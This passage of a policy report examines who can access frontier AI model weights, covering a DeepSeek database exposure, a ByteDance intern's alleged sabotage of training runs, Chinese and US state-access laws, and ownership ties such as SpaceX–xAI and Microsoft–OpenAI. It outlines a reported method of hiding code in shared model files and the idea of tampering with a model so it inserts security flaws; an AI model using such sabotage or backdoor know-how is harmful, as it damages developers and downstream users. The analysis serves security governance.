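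An incident in January 2025 is better evidence about DeepSeek's own systems. The security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys, and DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it. DeepSeek had signed the commitments the month before, and signatories promise to encrypt and restrict this kind of operational data. The exposure shows that one basic control failed, but not that anyone could have reached DeepSeek's weights or that its research systems were equally exposed.

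Less is known about Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot. Zhipu and MiniMax have made the Seoul promise on insider threats, but what they have done to keep it is unconfirmed. Moonshot has made neither promise and has no shareholder reports to publish, so it has the least public evidence of any kind. The Chinese text of the commitments and CAICT's report contain no rule on staff access to weights. The companies' own Chinese-language papers, security pages and filings may address the subject, but this is unconfirmed.

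### The ByteDance intern

The best-documented insider case at any of the seven companies involved sabotage rather than theft. In October 2024, after rumours spread on Chinese social media, ByteDance said it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with model training in a research project. The intern worked in its commercialisation technology team, which supports the advertising business.

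ByteDance said rumours that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars were seriously exaggerated. It also said the incident had not affected its commercial products or its large language models. The company reported the intern to his university and to industry associations.

In November 2024 Chinese media reported that ByteDance had sued the former intern in a court in Beijing's Haidian district, seeking eight million yuan (about 1.1 million dollars) in damages and a public apology. In an internal notice quoted in the reports, ByteDance said the intern was unhappy with how his team allocated resources, and that in June and July he wrote and altered code to attack his colleagues' training runs. ByteDance also said he had denied this and blamed other interns. It is unconfirmed whether the court has ruled, so this account of what he did remains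 ByteDance's allegation.

Anonymous posts described a possible method, which ByteDance did not confirm. Researchers often load a shared model file at the start of their own experiments, and some file formats can carry program code as well as weights. If someone hides code in such a file, the code runs on the computer of every colleague who loads the file, with that colleague's permissions. It could stop a training run or quietly change the run's settings to make the results worse, and the colleagues might spend weeks looking for a mistake in their own work.

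The relevant controls in this case are limits on who can change shared files and code, review of each change by a second person, and records that link every change to an account. Whatever the method, controls against theft would have been of little use. An alarm for large transfers would not have gone off, because nothing left the company, and encrypted storage would not have helped if the intern was allowed to work on the project.

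The case also shows that job titles are a poor guide to access. The intern led a paper while at ByteDance that won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in December 2024. Research of that kind needs large amounts of computing power and shared code, so any limit based on seniority would have had to make an exception for him.

ByteDance said which projects were unaffected, which is more than some companies disclose after an incident. But it did not say which permissions the intern had, how it discovered the interference, or what it changed afterwards. Volcano Engine signed the AI Safety Commitments about two months after ByteDance's statement. The commitments include a promise to detect poisoned training data, but this would not clearly cover an employee who attacks the training code.

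### What Chinese standards advise

TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, lists the stealing and altering of a model's parameters among the risks in its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, published in September 2024. The committee issued version 2.0 in 2025. China Daily reports that the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by experts from many countries, highlighted version 2.0 for its guidance on risks and countermeasures throughout an AI system's life. It is unconfirmed whether either version advises developers to limit how many staff can access model weights.

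TC260's 2024 security requirements for public generative AI services are more concrete. They call for providers to separate the systems that train a model from those that serve it to users, to prevent data leaks and improper access. This separation would keep an employee who runs the public service out of the training cluster, but it would not restrict the researchers who work there.

CAICT recommends least privilege, a control that American developers also name, but applies it to the cloud operating systems on which companies deploy models. It also recommends encrypted storage, several kinds of identity check at login, and detailed rules on network access. Its section on access control mostly covers which users may reach which applications and documents. A company could follow all of this advice and still allow every researcher to copy the weights.

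In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published the most ambitious Chinese text on severe risks, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, with Concordia AI. Concordia AI describes it as a guideline for developers of general-purpose models. The framework sets early warning indicators and red lines for dangers such as models that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, deceive people, or copy themselves. A companion study tested 18 leading models against these limits.

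These dangers are all things a model might do or help someone do. An employee copying or altering the weights is a different problem, but the framework's chapters on mitigation and governance could cover it. What those chapters recommend on weight access is unconfirmed. The framework binds no company. None of the seven developers wrote it, and Concordia AI does not report that any of them has adopted it.

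### Possible reasons for the lack of detail

The simplest explanation is that Chinese developers release most of their model weights, so they may see little point in describing how they guard them. DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax all publish their main models, though each model stays secret before release, perhaps only for months. If this were the main reason, companies with closed models would disclose more than companies with open ones. Comparing ByteDance, whose models are mostly closed, with DeepSeek would test this. Alibaba would be an even better test because it has both kinds, and a reader could check whether it says more about protecting its closed Qwen models than its open ones.

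Differences in regulation probably matter at least as much. American developers, including xAI, added detail when laws required it. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes Chinese regulators as focused on information security and on keeping AI-generated content within state rules, rather than on catastrophic misuse. Chinese developers register their algorithms with the authorities and submit safety assessments, so officials may have details that the public doesn't. If the forms for those submissions include a question about who can access the weights, that would help settle how much the rules matter. It would also help if Chinese companies published detailed answers soon after a new rule on weight security.

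Language is a weaker explanation, because the Chinese and English versions of the commitments match on this point and companies that list in Hong Kong publish their prospectuses in both languages. Foreign readers do miss documents that exist only in Chinese, however, and the 43 practices that companies disclosed in 2025 are a good place to look for them. Translating DeepSeek's or ByteDance's security pages might also turn up something new, since neither company has to write for foreign investors.

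Finally, some companies may say little because their controls are weak. The ByteDance case and the open DeepSeek database are evidence of failures, but they don't establish that weak controls explain the silence, because xAI and Microsoft also had failures and still published frameworks. Weak controls are more plausible at the largest companies because, according to CAICT, AI safety there often belongs to a single business unit that struggles to coordinate the IT, research and legal departments. Limiting access to weights would need all three departments to cooperate.

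The simulated insider attack that RAND recommends would reveal more about insider access than any of these documents. The Haidian court may already have some of this information, since ByteDance would have to show which files its intern could change and how it traced the changes to him.

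## How far the Chinese state can act through a developer's staff

A Chinese developer could restrict its own engineers as tightly as RAND recommends and still receive a demand for its model from the government. Critics of Chinese AI companies often argue as follows:

- Chinese law lets the state demand cooperation from companies and their staff.
- Companies cannot refuse.
- The state would want what developers hold, such as weights, unreleased models or users' data.
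- Therefore, no access control that a Chinese developer publishes excludes the state.

The conclusion is plausible if officials go to a company's management. It is too strong if they secretly recruit one engineer.

### What the laws let officials demand

The most quoted provision is Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), which says that "any organization or citizen shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work" (translation reproduced in The Diplomat, 2019). Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require this help. Under Article 16, officers with the right papers may enter restricted premises, question people, and examine or obtain files. The law doesn't mention AI models, but weights are files, so officers could probably demand them like any other company record.

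The Data Security Law of 2021 covers weights more clearly, because it defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise. Under Article 35, police and state security agencies that need data for national security or a criminal investigation must follow strict approval procedures, and whoever holds the data must cooperate. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, or about $74,000. That fine would matter little to a company of Alibaba's size, so any real pressure to comply would have to come from elsewhere.

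Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to give public security and national security agencies "technical support and assistance" for lawful national security work and criminal investigations, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation of the text as amended in October 2025. The term "network operators" is broad enough to include all seven Chinese developers. Article 32 forbids departments to reuse information they obtain while protecting cybersecurity, but this limit does not clearly apply to what agencies obtain under Article 30.

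The same law requires some of the controls that Chinese developers don't describe in public. Network operators must protect their data against leaks, theft and tampering, and keep network logs for at least six months. A developer that obeys this rule should have some record if an engineer copies files, though the law doesn't specifically require a log of who opened the weights.

Intelligence officers can also bypass the company and approach an engineer directly, because Article 7 covers citizens as well as organisations. It obliges them to keep secret any intelligence work they know of, so an engineer who agreed to help might never tell the employer. But the engineer could hand over only what he or she had access to. At a company with RAND's SL3 controls, the engineer would need other people's approval to copy the weights, just as a rival's spy would. Those controls would be useless if management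 agreed to help, because it could grant the access.

### Whether a company could refuse

Murray Scot Tanner, a China analyst, set out the broad reading of the intelligence law for Lawfare in 2017. Under Article 28, people who "obstruct" intelligence work face penalties ranging from a warning or up to 15 days' detention to criminal prosecution. Tanner noted that the law does not define obstruction or distinguish it from failure to help. It also describes intelligence work as protecting almost any national interest, including economic prosperity. NCSC (2023), the US government's counterintelligence centre, warned that Chinese laws may also compel Chinese nationals who work for American firms in China to help. If so, the risk would extend to local staff of Microsoft or Amazon.

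Lawyers for Chinese companies have read the law more narrowly. In 2018 two lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun told the US Federal Communications Commission, on Huawei's behalf, that Chinese law did not authorise officials to order the company to plant spyware or back doors in its equipment. The text partly supports a narrow reading. Article 7 requires cooperation only "according to law", Article 8 requires agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of organisations, and Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or leak trade secrets. Article 27 allows anyone to report an agency that breaks these rules.

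Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, replied in 2019 that what mattered was whether anything would stop officials from making such a demand, whatever the statutes authorised. Jeremy Daum, a Yale researcher and the founder of China Law Translate (The Wire China, 2025), also doubts that the wording is decisive, and titled his 2024 essay on the subject *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why It Doesn't Matter*.

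The narrow reading is a reasonable account of the text, but the broad reading probably better predicts what would happen. A company that thought a demand unlawful would have to complain to other authorities of the same state, which also controls its licences. No judge outside the security system has to approve the demand first. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* describes the law as codifying existing practice, which suggests that agencies already expected cooperation before 2017.

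It is still an overstatement to say that companies "cannot refuse" the Chinese state as a whole. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Alibaba and Tencent had declined to give customers' loan data to a state-backed credit agency. A credit agency has far less power than an intelligence service, but the case shows that large companies sometimes resist official requests. It is unconfirmed whether any Chinese AI developer has received or refused a demand for its weights, and the secrecy rule would hide either event.

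### Party committees, state shares and filings

Officials may not need a formal demand if they already have a position inside the company. China's Company Law requires companies to let the Communist Party set up an organisation and to provide the conditions for its activities. Party rules call for a branch wherever three or more members work. In private companies, these branches are supposed to promote the Party's policies and see that the company obeys the law. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have party committees, but it is unconfirmed whether the smaller developers do.

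A party committee gives the Party a permanent way to reach a developer's staff and learn who works on what. It does not by itself give anyone access to the weights. Its members have whatever access their jobs give them, so a committee led by a senior executive would matter much more than one led by someone in human resources. Party membership is common in China and is not evidence that an engineer would copy a model for the state.

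State shareholdings give the state formal rights within a company. Reuters and others reported that in 2021 a state-backed company bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main subsidiary in China and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A director can vote and ask managers for documents, but can't open a weight file unless the company grants access. TikTok, which ByteDance owns, said the subsidiary needed the arrangement to get Chinese news licences. It is unconfirmed whether the researchers who develop ByteDance's Seed models work for that subsidiary. State-backed local funds have also invested in Zhipu, but investors' rights usually cover accounts and votes, not model files.

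Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator before launching a public generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Inspectors may ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works, and the company must provide any technical help and data they need. Officials have also tested how models answer politically sensitive prompts. This lets them use a model before its release, but the rules do not expressly require developers to hand over the weights. The rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so a model that only staff use needs no filing.

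The closest thing to state control over the weights is a set of export controls on 23 AI technologies, which China's commerce and science ministries proposed on 16 October 2026. The controls would require a licence to send abroad the weights, key checkpoints or source code of the largest or most capable models, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A model would qualify if it used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten best on measures such as performance or usage. ChinaTalk counts only four Chinese models above the parameter threshold, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, and none known to have reached the computing threshold.

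The licensing rules were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). However, the ministries imposed a temporary registration requirement immediately. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Chinese law firm, lists the licensing of model weights for use abroad among the exports that companies must register. On the form, companies state the recipient, the end use and how secret the technology is. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a social media account affiliated with state television, cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

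Officials learn from registration where weights are going, and licensing would let them block a transfer, but neither gives them a copy of the weights. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and it offered automatic licences for open-source releases. The proposal is good evidence that the state considers weights valuable enough to control, but weaker evidence that it wants to take them from the companies.

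### Travel limits and collected passports

The reported cases also mostly concern keeping people and technology in China. The Information, citing three unnamed people familiar with DeepSeek, reported in March 2025 that the company's executives had barred some staff who develop its models from travelling abroad freely. Two other unnamed people said that the government of Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, is based, was screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders. NDTV, which relayed the report, wrote that High-Flyer was holding key employees' passports.

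Reports differ on who ordered the limits on DeepSeek employees' travel. The Information attributes them to DeepSeek's executives, while NDTV links them to tighter government rules. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* concluded that it was unclear whether the company or the authorities were responsible. A company can have its own reasons to stop researchers from leaving for a rival, so The Information's report alone doesn't show state control of DeepSeek's staff.

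Later reports make the state's role clearer. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that the travel limits had spread to other private companies, including Alibaba. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, employers asked top engineers for their passports, saying their work might expose them to state or commercial secrets. They described this sometimes as company policy and sometimes as government guidance. According to Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, by late September some executives' spouses and children also needed Beijing's approval for even short trips abroad. These reports also rest on unnamed sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

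If the reports are accurate, the state is treating AI researchers as an insider risk, much as a developer would, and trying to stop them from taking knowledge abroad. The travel limits also give officials leverage, because an engineer who needs permission for a child to study abroad has a strong reason to agree to an unrelated request. Officials could use that leverage to obtain weights or user data, but none of the reports describes them doing so.

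### The Manus founders

The Manus case is better documented because it ended in a public order. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its office from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025, and Meta announced in December that it was buying the company for $2 billion. Chinese authorities said they would review the deal because Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology, according to Fortune (2026).

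In March 2026 officials at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned Manus co-founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to Beijing, questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules, and told them they could not leave China. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to the Financial Times, which cited three unnamed people. Meta replied that its purchase of Manus "complied fully with applicable law", according to The American Bazaar (2026). On 27 April the commission formally ordered Meta to undo the purchase, The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reported. Whether the founders can now leave China is unconfirmed.

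Moving a company's headquarters abroad does not put its staff beyond the Chinese state's reach. Both Manus founders lived in Singapore, but officials could act against them once they returned to China. The case is therefore the best evidence for the premise that companies find it hard to refuse the state. It doesn't show that the state used the founders to gain access to Manus's systems. The commission acted under investment rules to prevent Meta from owning the company. The October registration rules now also cover such deals by requiring a Chinese company to register before a foreign owner takes control of its technology.

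### What US officials say about DeepSeek

American officials have made more direct claims about state access. In June 2025 an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue. The official also said that DeepSeek shared user information with China's surveillance network. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about its privacy practices. In April 2025 a US House committee on China reported that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through systems linked to the state-owned company China Mobile.

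China's foreign ministry had already answered similar concerns in February 2025, when other governments began to restrict the app. It said that the government had never required companies to collect or store data illegally and never would. This reply does not cover the most important case, a demand that is legal in China, as one made under the Data Security Law could be.

The State Department official's claims, if true, would be the best evidence that the Chinese state wants user data and gets it. But the official was anonymous and published no documents to support the claims. Bans on using DeepSeek on government devices add little evidence, because a careful department might impose one based on what Chinese law permits, without any sign that data had reached the state. Some bureaus of the US Commerce Department, for example, told staff not to use DeepSeek "to help keep Department of Commerce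 information systems safe", according to an email quoted in Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*.

### How American access compares

The US government can also compel companies to help it. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, it has ordered communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. The companies usually cannot tell anyone about the orders. Congress renewed this power for two years in April 2024, and its status since April 2026 is unconfirmed. A company that runs a chatbot might well count as a communications company, so a foreign user of an American model has some of the same worries as a foreign user of DeepSeek.

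American companies have more ways to resist, though they don't always win. Yahoo challenged surveillance orders in a secret court and lost in 2008. The government had threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day, which the public learned only in 2014. In 2016 Apple publicly refused a court order to help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in. No Chinese technology company is known to have had a comparable public fight with an intelligence agency.

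| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who must help | Any organisation or citizen | Whoever a particular statute, warrant or order covers |
| Courts | No outside judge needs to approve an intelligence demand | Judges approve warrants, though the FBI can demand some records without one; companies can challenge orders |
| Publicity | Anyone who knows of intelligence work must keep it secret | Secrecy orders are common, but companies publish rough counts of demands and some rulings come out later |
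| Tests before release | Compulsory for many public services; focus on content | Voluntary agreements; focus on national security |

The best-documented case of officials using powerful unreleased models is American. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Developers often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and testing can take place in classified facilities. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed earlier agreements in August 2024 and have since renegotiated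 them.

Microsoft's and xAI's insiders therefore include federal employees, at least for some models. NIST doesn't specify how many evaluators there are, or whether they receive weights or only send questions to a model on the developer's servers, which would expose much less. The announcement doesn't mention Meta or Amazon, and it is unconfirmed whether either has a similar agreement.

These tests are voluntary and their outlines are public, so they are very different from a secret demand under China's intelligence law. A company could in principle end an agreement and say so. But a government that buys software from Microsoft and xAI has ways to penalize them for refusing, and the public can't see what happens in a classified test. The American system protects companies from the state better than China's does, mainly through courts and a press that can report a dispute. Neither country's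 published rules guarantee that the government can't get access to a developer's weights.

### What the state could gain when weights are public

DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax publish the weights of their main models, so Chinese officials can download them like anyone else. An insider could still give them a new model before its release. ChinaTalk points out that developers of open-weight models usually keep their training data and training code private, and these could help a state laboratory build its own models.

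The public version may also lack abilities that an intelligence agency would want. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November 2026 that Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it and that Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the companies kept the earlier versions, their staff may have access to stronger hacking tools than the public does. Alibaba did not publish the weights of its newest Qwen flagship, so even the weights of the version the public uses would be worth stealing.

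User data is a separate target from the model, and publishing the weights does not protect it. Someone who runs DeepSeek's model on their own computer sends the company nothing, but DeepSeek's app stores its users' conversations in China. An agency that wanted to know what a foreign official had asked the chatbot would need those records.

The state could also use an insider to tamper with a model before its developer publishes it, for instance by training it to insert security flaws into code. The altered weights would reach even companies that run the model on their own servers to avoid sending data to China. There is no public evidence that a Chinese developer has released such a model. Requiring a second engineer to review each training run would make such tampering harder for a single recruited employee, but would not protect against a change that management had agreed to.

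## How ownership and partnerships widen the circle of access

A parent company, sister company or licensed partner may already have access to a developer's models under an ordinary contract, while a government has to demand access or recruit someone who has it. The developer can leave those companies' staff out of a disclosure without writing anything false.

Suppose an AI subsidiary states that fewer than 50 of its employees can read its weights, and the true number is 25. But 40 administrators and security staff at the parent company can also read them, as can 15 engineers at a sister company. The statement is accurate, but it leaves out more than two thirds of the 80 people with access.

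### xAI, X, SpaceX and Tesla

xAI is the best-documented case of common ownership. It bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its stock market listing. TaxProf Blog (2026) notes that reports described the purchase as a reverse triangular merger. In such a deal, the buyer sets up a shell company that merges into the target, and the target survives as a subsidiary. xAI could therefore keep its contracts, its staff and their logins, and go on publishing documents in its own name.

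Tesla is less closely tied to SpaceX. It owned less than 1 percent of SpaceX's main class of shares in May 2026, and Elon Musk owned about 20 percent of Tesla in late 2025. Musk is chief executive of both companies and held 85.1 percent of the votes at SpaceX before the listing. SpaceX owns Grok's weights and can give its own staff access to them, but Tesla's staff would need an agreement or Musk's permission.

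Such agreements exist, but their content is mostly secret. SpaceX reports that xAI has "commercial, licensing, and support agreements" with Tesla, under which xAI obtained about $1 billion of goods and services between the start of 2024 and April 2026. Much of that was probably for Megapacks, the large Tesla batteries that xAI uses at its data centres. Tesla paid xAI only about $3 million from 2025 to April 2026. SpaceX doesn't separate licences from batteries in these figures, so they don't show whether Tesla has a copy of any model. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reports that xAI's holding company got much of its revenue from Musk's other businesses, which suggests that they are among its main customers.

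The clearest sign of shared technical work is Macrohard, a platform of AI agents meant to carry out whole business processes. Electrek (2026) quotes SpaceX as saying that it is developing Macrohard "together with Tesla" and that the platform will benefit from Tesla's next generation of processors. Tesla's engineers could contribute by sending requests to Grok through an interface, without access to the weights. But engineers who adapt a model to a new chip often need to run it on that chip, which means loading the weights. It is unconfirmed whether Tesla's engineers load the weights or only send requests. One of the API keys that leaked in 2025 also gave access to private models that appeared to be adapted for SpaceX and Tesla, so some sharing probably began before the merger.

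### Whether xAI's framework covers its affiliates

xAI's current framework took effect almost five months after SpaceX bought the company, but xAI makes its promises there in the name of "xAI LLC". It does not mention SpaceX, Tesla, affiliates or contractors in the framework, and it mentions X only as a place where it watches for public comments about incidents.

A technical control can still apply to an affiliate's staff. If xAI's systems check every login against a role, a SpaceX engineer needs a role just as an xAI engineer does. That engineer could also reasonably count among the insider threats that xAI says it defends against. Tesla might be one of the trusted partners to which xAI may offer a model's full functionality. But the framework neither includes nor excludes affiliates, and the safest reading is that it commits only xAI LLC.

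California's SB 53 is less ambiguous on this point because it covers both internal and external parties, and an affiliate has to be one or the other.

Musk is the hardest case, because he can appoint most of SpaceX's directors. xAI doesn't say whether he could obtain a copy of the weights, order a change to a model or approve a Tesla engineer's access without anyone else's agreement.

SpaceX planned to have its audit committee review dealings worth more than $120,000 with directors, executives and certain affiliates, though the policy approves some kinds in advance. This review is a safeguard for shareholders' money. If ten Tesla engineers got free use of an unreleased model, the arrangement might have no obvious price, and the committee might never review it.

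### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

Microsoft doesn't control OpenAI, but its published rights to OpenAI's models are stronger than Tesla's rights to xAI's. Microsoft has described these rights in three posts. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) said it had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, "inclusive of model and infrastructure", for use in products such as its Copilot assistant. At the time, the contract ran through 2030.

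A new agreement in October 2025 separated models from research. Microsoft (2025) held about 27 percent of OpenAI at that point, and described the rights as follows:

| What the rights cover | How long they last | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Through 2032 | After artificial general intelligence (AGI), "appropriate safety guardrails" apply; no rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware |
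| Research, meaning confidential methods for developing models | Through 2030, or until an expert panel verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, if that comes first | Weights, architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models don't count as research |

Microsoft adds that it "retains these non-Research IP rights", in a sentence that lists model weights. This most naturally means that Microsoft has a legal right to the weights of OpenAI's models, and that this right doesn't end when the research rights do. Fortune (2025) instead reported that Microsoft would not have access to the weights and core architectural details of some models. A list of what the research rights exclude can be mistaken for a list of what Microsoft can't have. Microsoft's own wording is better evidence than Fortune's report, though the full contract would be better evidence than either.

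Microsoft's definition of research also includes "models intended for internal deployment or research only", which are the models that matter most for insider access. If OpenAI finished such a model in 2027 and kept it internal, Microsoft would have rights to it until the end of 2030 under the October terms. If the panel verified AGI in 2029, those rights would end then, but Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's other models for three more years.

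Microsoft (2026) announced the latest known terms on 27 April 2026. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can grant similar rights to others. OpenAI can also now offer all its products on any cloud, which may add more hosts. Neither Microsoft's post nor OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP*, which gives the same terms, lists the research rights or weights, so it is unconfirmed whether the October provisions on them still apply.

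Microsoft's legal right to OpenAI's weights does not mean that its engineers can open a copy on a Microsoft server. Microsoft could use the models in Copilot through a locked-down service that gives nobody access to the files. However, the October agreement limits how much computing power Microsoft may use if it draws on OpenAI's intellectual property to build its own AGI before anyone declares AGI. That limit would be pointless unless the two companies expected Microsoft's researchers to work with some of OpenAI's technology. In an undated joint statement, Microsoft and OpenAI also said they work closely across research and engineering.

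It is also unclear whose access rules would govern the licensed weights. Microsoft's framework governs models Microsoft develops itself, and it is unconfirmed whether OpenAI's controls bind Microsoft's employees, so a copy of an OpenAI model at Microsoft could fall outside both.

### Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic

Amazon and Google are the largest outside shareholders in Anthropic, which listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Amazon was to hold 14.7 percent and Google 13.7 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon could have held 23.8 percent by converting all its loans to Anthropic into shares, but it chose not to waive a cap on its ownership.

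These shares give neither company a vote. They become ordinary voting stock only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's founders together control a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on normal matters, according to thezvi's newsletter commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. So Amazon, unlike SpaceX at xAI, can't use its shares to appoint managers who would give it access to the weights.

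Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic may even make theft less attractive to them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, puts the stakes' combined value at more than $300 billion. Both companies develop competing models, but either would damage its own investment by leaking Claude. This gives their management a reason not to steal or leak the model, but it does little to deter an employee who wants to sell a copy.

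Hosting contracts are a better guide than shareholdings to who might reach Anthropic's weights. According to thezvi's commentary, Anthropic has committed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, and up to $86 billion with two smaller companies, Nscale and Lambda. Anthropic also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from SpaceX's AI division, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Only two of these six suppliers are among Anthropic's main shareholders. Each supplier's potential access depends on what Anthropic runs on its systems and on technical barriers such as those Amazon describes for Bedrock. It is unconfirmed whether any investment agreement gives Amazon or Google separate rights to the weights or to unreleased models.

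### Alibaba's stakes in its competitors

Alibaba has invested in several of the Chinese developers it competes with. In 2024 it disclosed that it had paid about $800 million for roughly 36 percent of Moonshot AI, and press reports also name it as an investor in Zhipu and MiniMax. The current size of these stakes is unconfirmed, as is whether any of them includes a licence, a board seat or access to weights.

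A 36 percent stake would normally bring more influence than Amazon has at Anthropic, especially if the shares carry votes. But Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax publish their main models, so special access would be valuable mainly before a release or for material they keep private. If one of these companies trains its models on Alibaba's cloud, the hosting arrangement may matter more than the shares, as it does for Anthropic.

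| Relationship | What is documented | Does it give weight access? |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX and xAI | Full ownership | SpaceX could grant it to its staff; who has it is unconfirmed |
| Tesla and xAI | Licensing and support agreements; joint work on Macrohard | Unconfirmed |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Licence to models and products through 2032 | A legal right to weights under the October 2025 terms; actual access by staff is unconfirmed |
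| Amazon, Google and Anthropic | Non-voting shares; cloud contracts | Not through the shares; hosting is a separate route |
| Alibaba and Moonshot AI | About 36 percent in 2024 | Unconfirmed |

### A small AI unit inside a large company

Even without partners, a model's developers may be a minority of the people who keep it running. SpaceX's filing shows that work on Grok is spread across several locations and teams. The engineers who design and train the model are based in Palo Alto, California. The main computing clusters are in and around Memphis, Tennessee, where other staff presumably maintain the machines, network and power supply. X builds Grok into its app, personalised feeds and advertising tools, so its product engineers need at least some access to the model.

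Any of these groups could hold permissions that a researcher in Palo Alto never sees. A storage administrator in Memphis might be able to copy a disk. A company-wide security team might be able to reset anyone's password, including the password of someone who can read the weights. An X engineer might be able to change the text that Grok receives with each question. SpaceX's filing shows that the work is divided among these groups, but not that anyone in them has such permissions.

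A subsidiary of xAI also leases computing equipment from the investment firm Valor under three contracts worth about $20.2 billion in total. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. The owner of leased machines doesn't normally have access to the data on them. But if the machines go back to Valor when a lease ends, xAI will have to erase every drive that held weights, and its framework has no rule for this.

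Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each publish their framework in the name of the whole company, which makes the problem simpler. The rules may still not cover every group of staff, but a Microsoft employee can't easily claim that the framework belongs to a different company, as a SpaceX employee could about xAI's.

### What a disclosure should answer about affiliates

Most of these relationships are already public, so a developer would reveal little to attackers by explaining how its access rules treat them. A useful disclosure would answer six questions:

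- Which legal entities do the rules bind? xAI could settle this by stating that they apply to anyone who can reach its systems, whoever employs them.
- Do the headcounts include people at parent companies, affiliates, licensees, contractors and hosts?
- Can each outside company only send requests to a model, or can it also run a copy, read the files or change them?
- Whose rules and logs apply to a partner's copy, and can the developer inspect those logs? OpenAI could answer this for Microsoft without publishing their contract.
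- Can an executive who runs two of the companies grant access alone?
- What happens when a relationship ends? An employee who moves from xAI to Tesla should lose the old login, and a partner whose licence expires should have to delete its copies and let someone check. Microsoft's research rights could end by 2030, but none of its three posts says what would then happen to any files it holds.

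## Whether releasing weights makes insider controls irrelevant

Several of the developers compared here publish the weights of their main models. One could argue that these developers need no insider controls, and owe the public no account of them, because the controls exist to stop people from copying weights and anyone can copy published ones. For example, a partner's promise to delete its copy of a model means little if anyone can download the same files.

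The argument is right about any model whose weights are already public. Moonshot has released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to the Chinese state media article *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026). An engineer who copied those files from Moonshot's servers now would gain nothing that a stranger couldn't download. Withdrawing a release would not restore insiders' exclusive access because, as Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out, copies would remain online.

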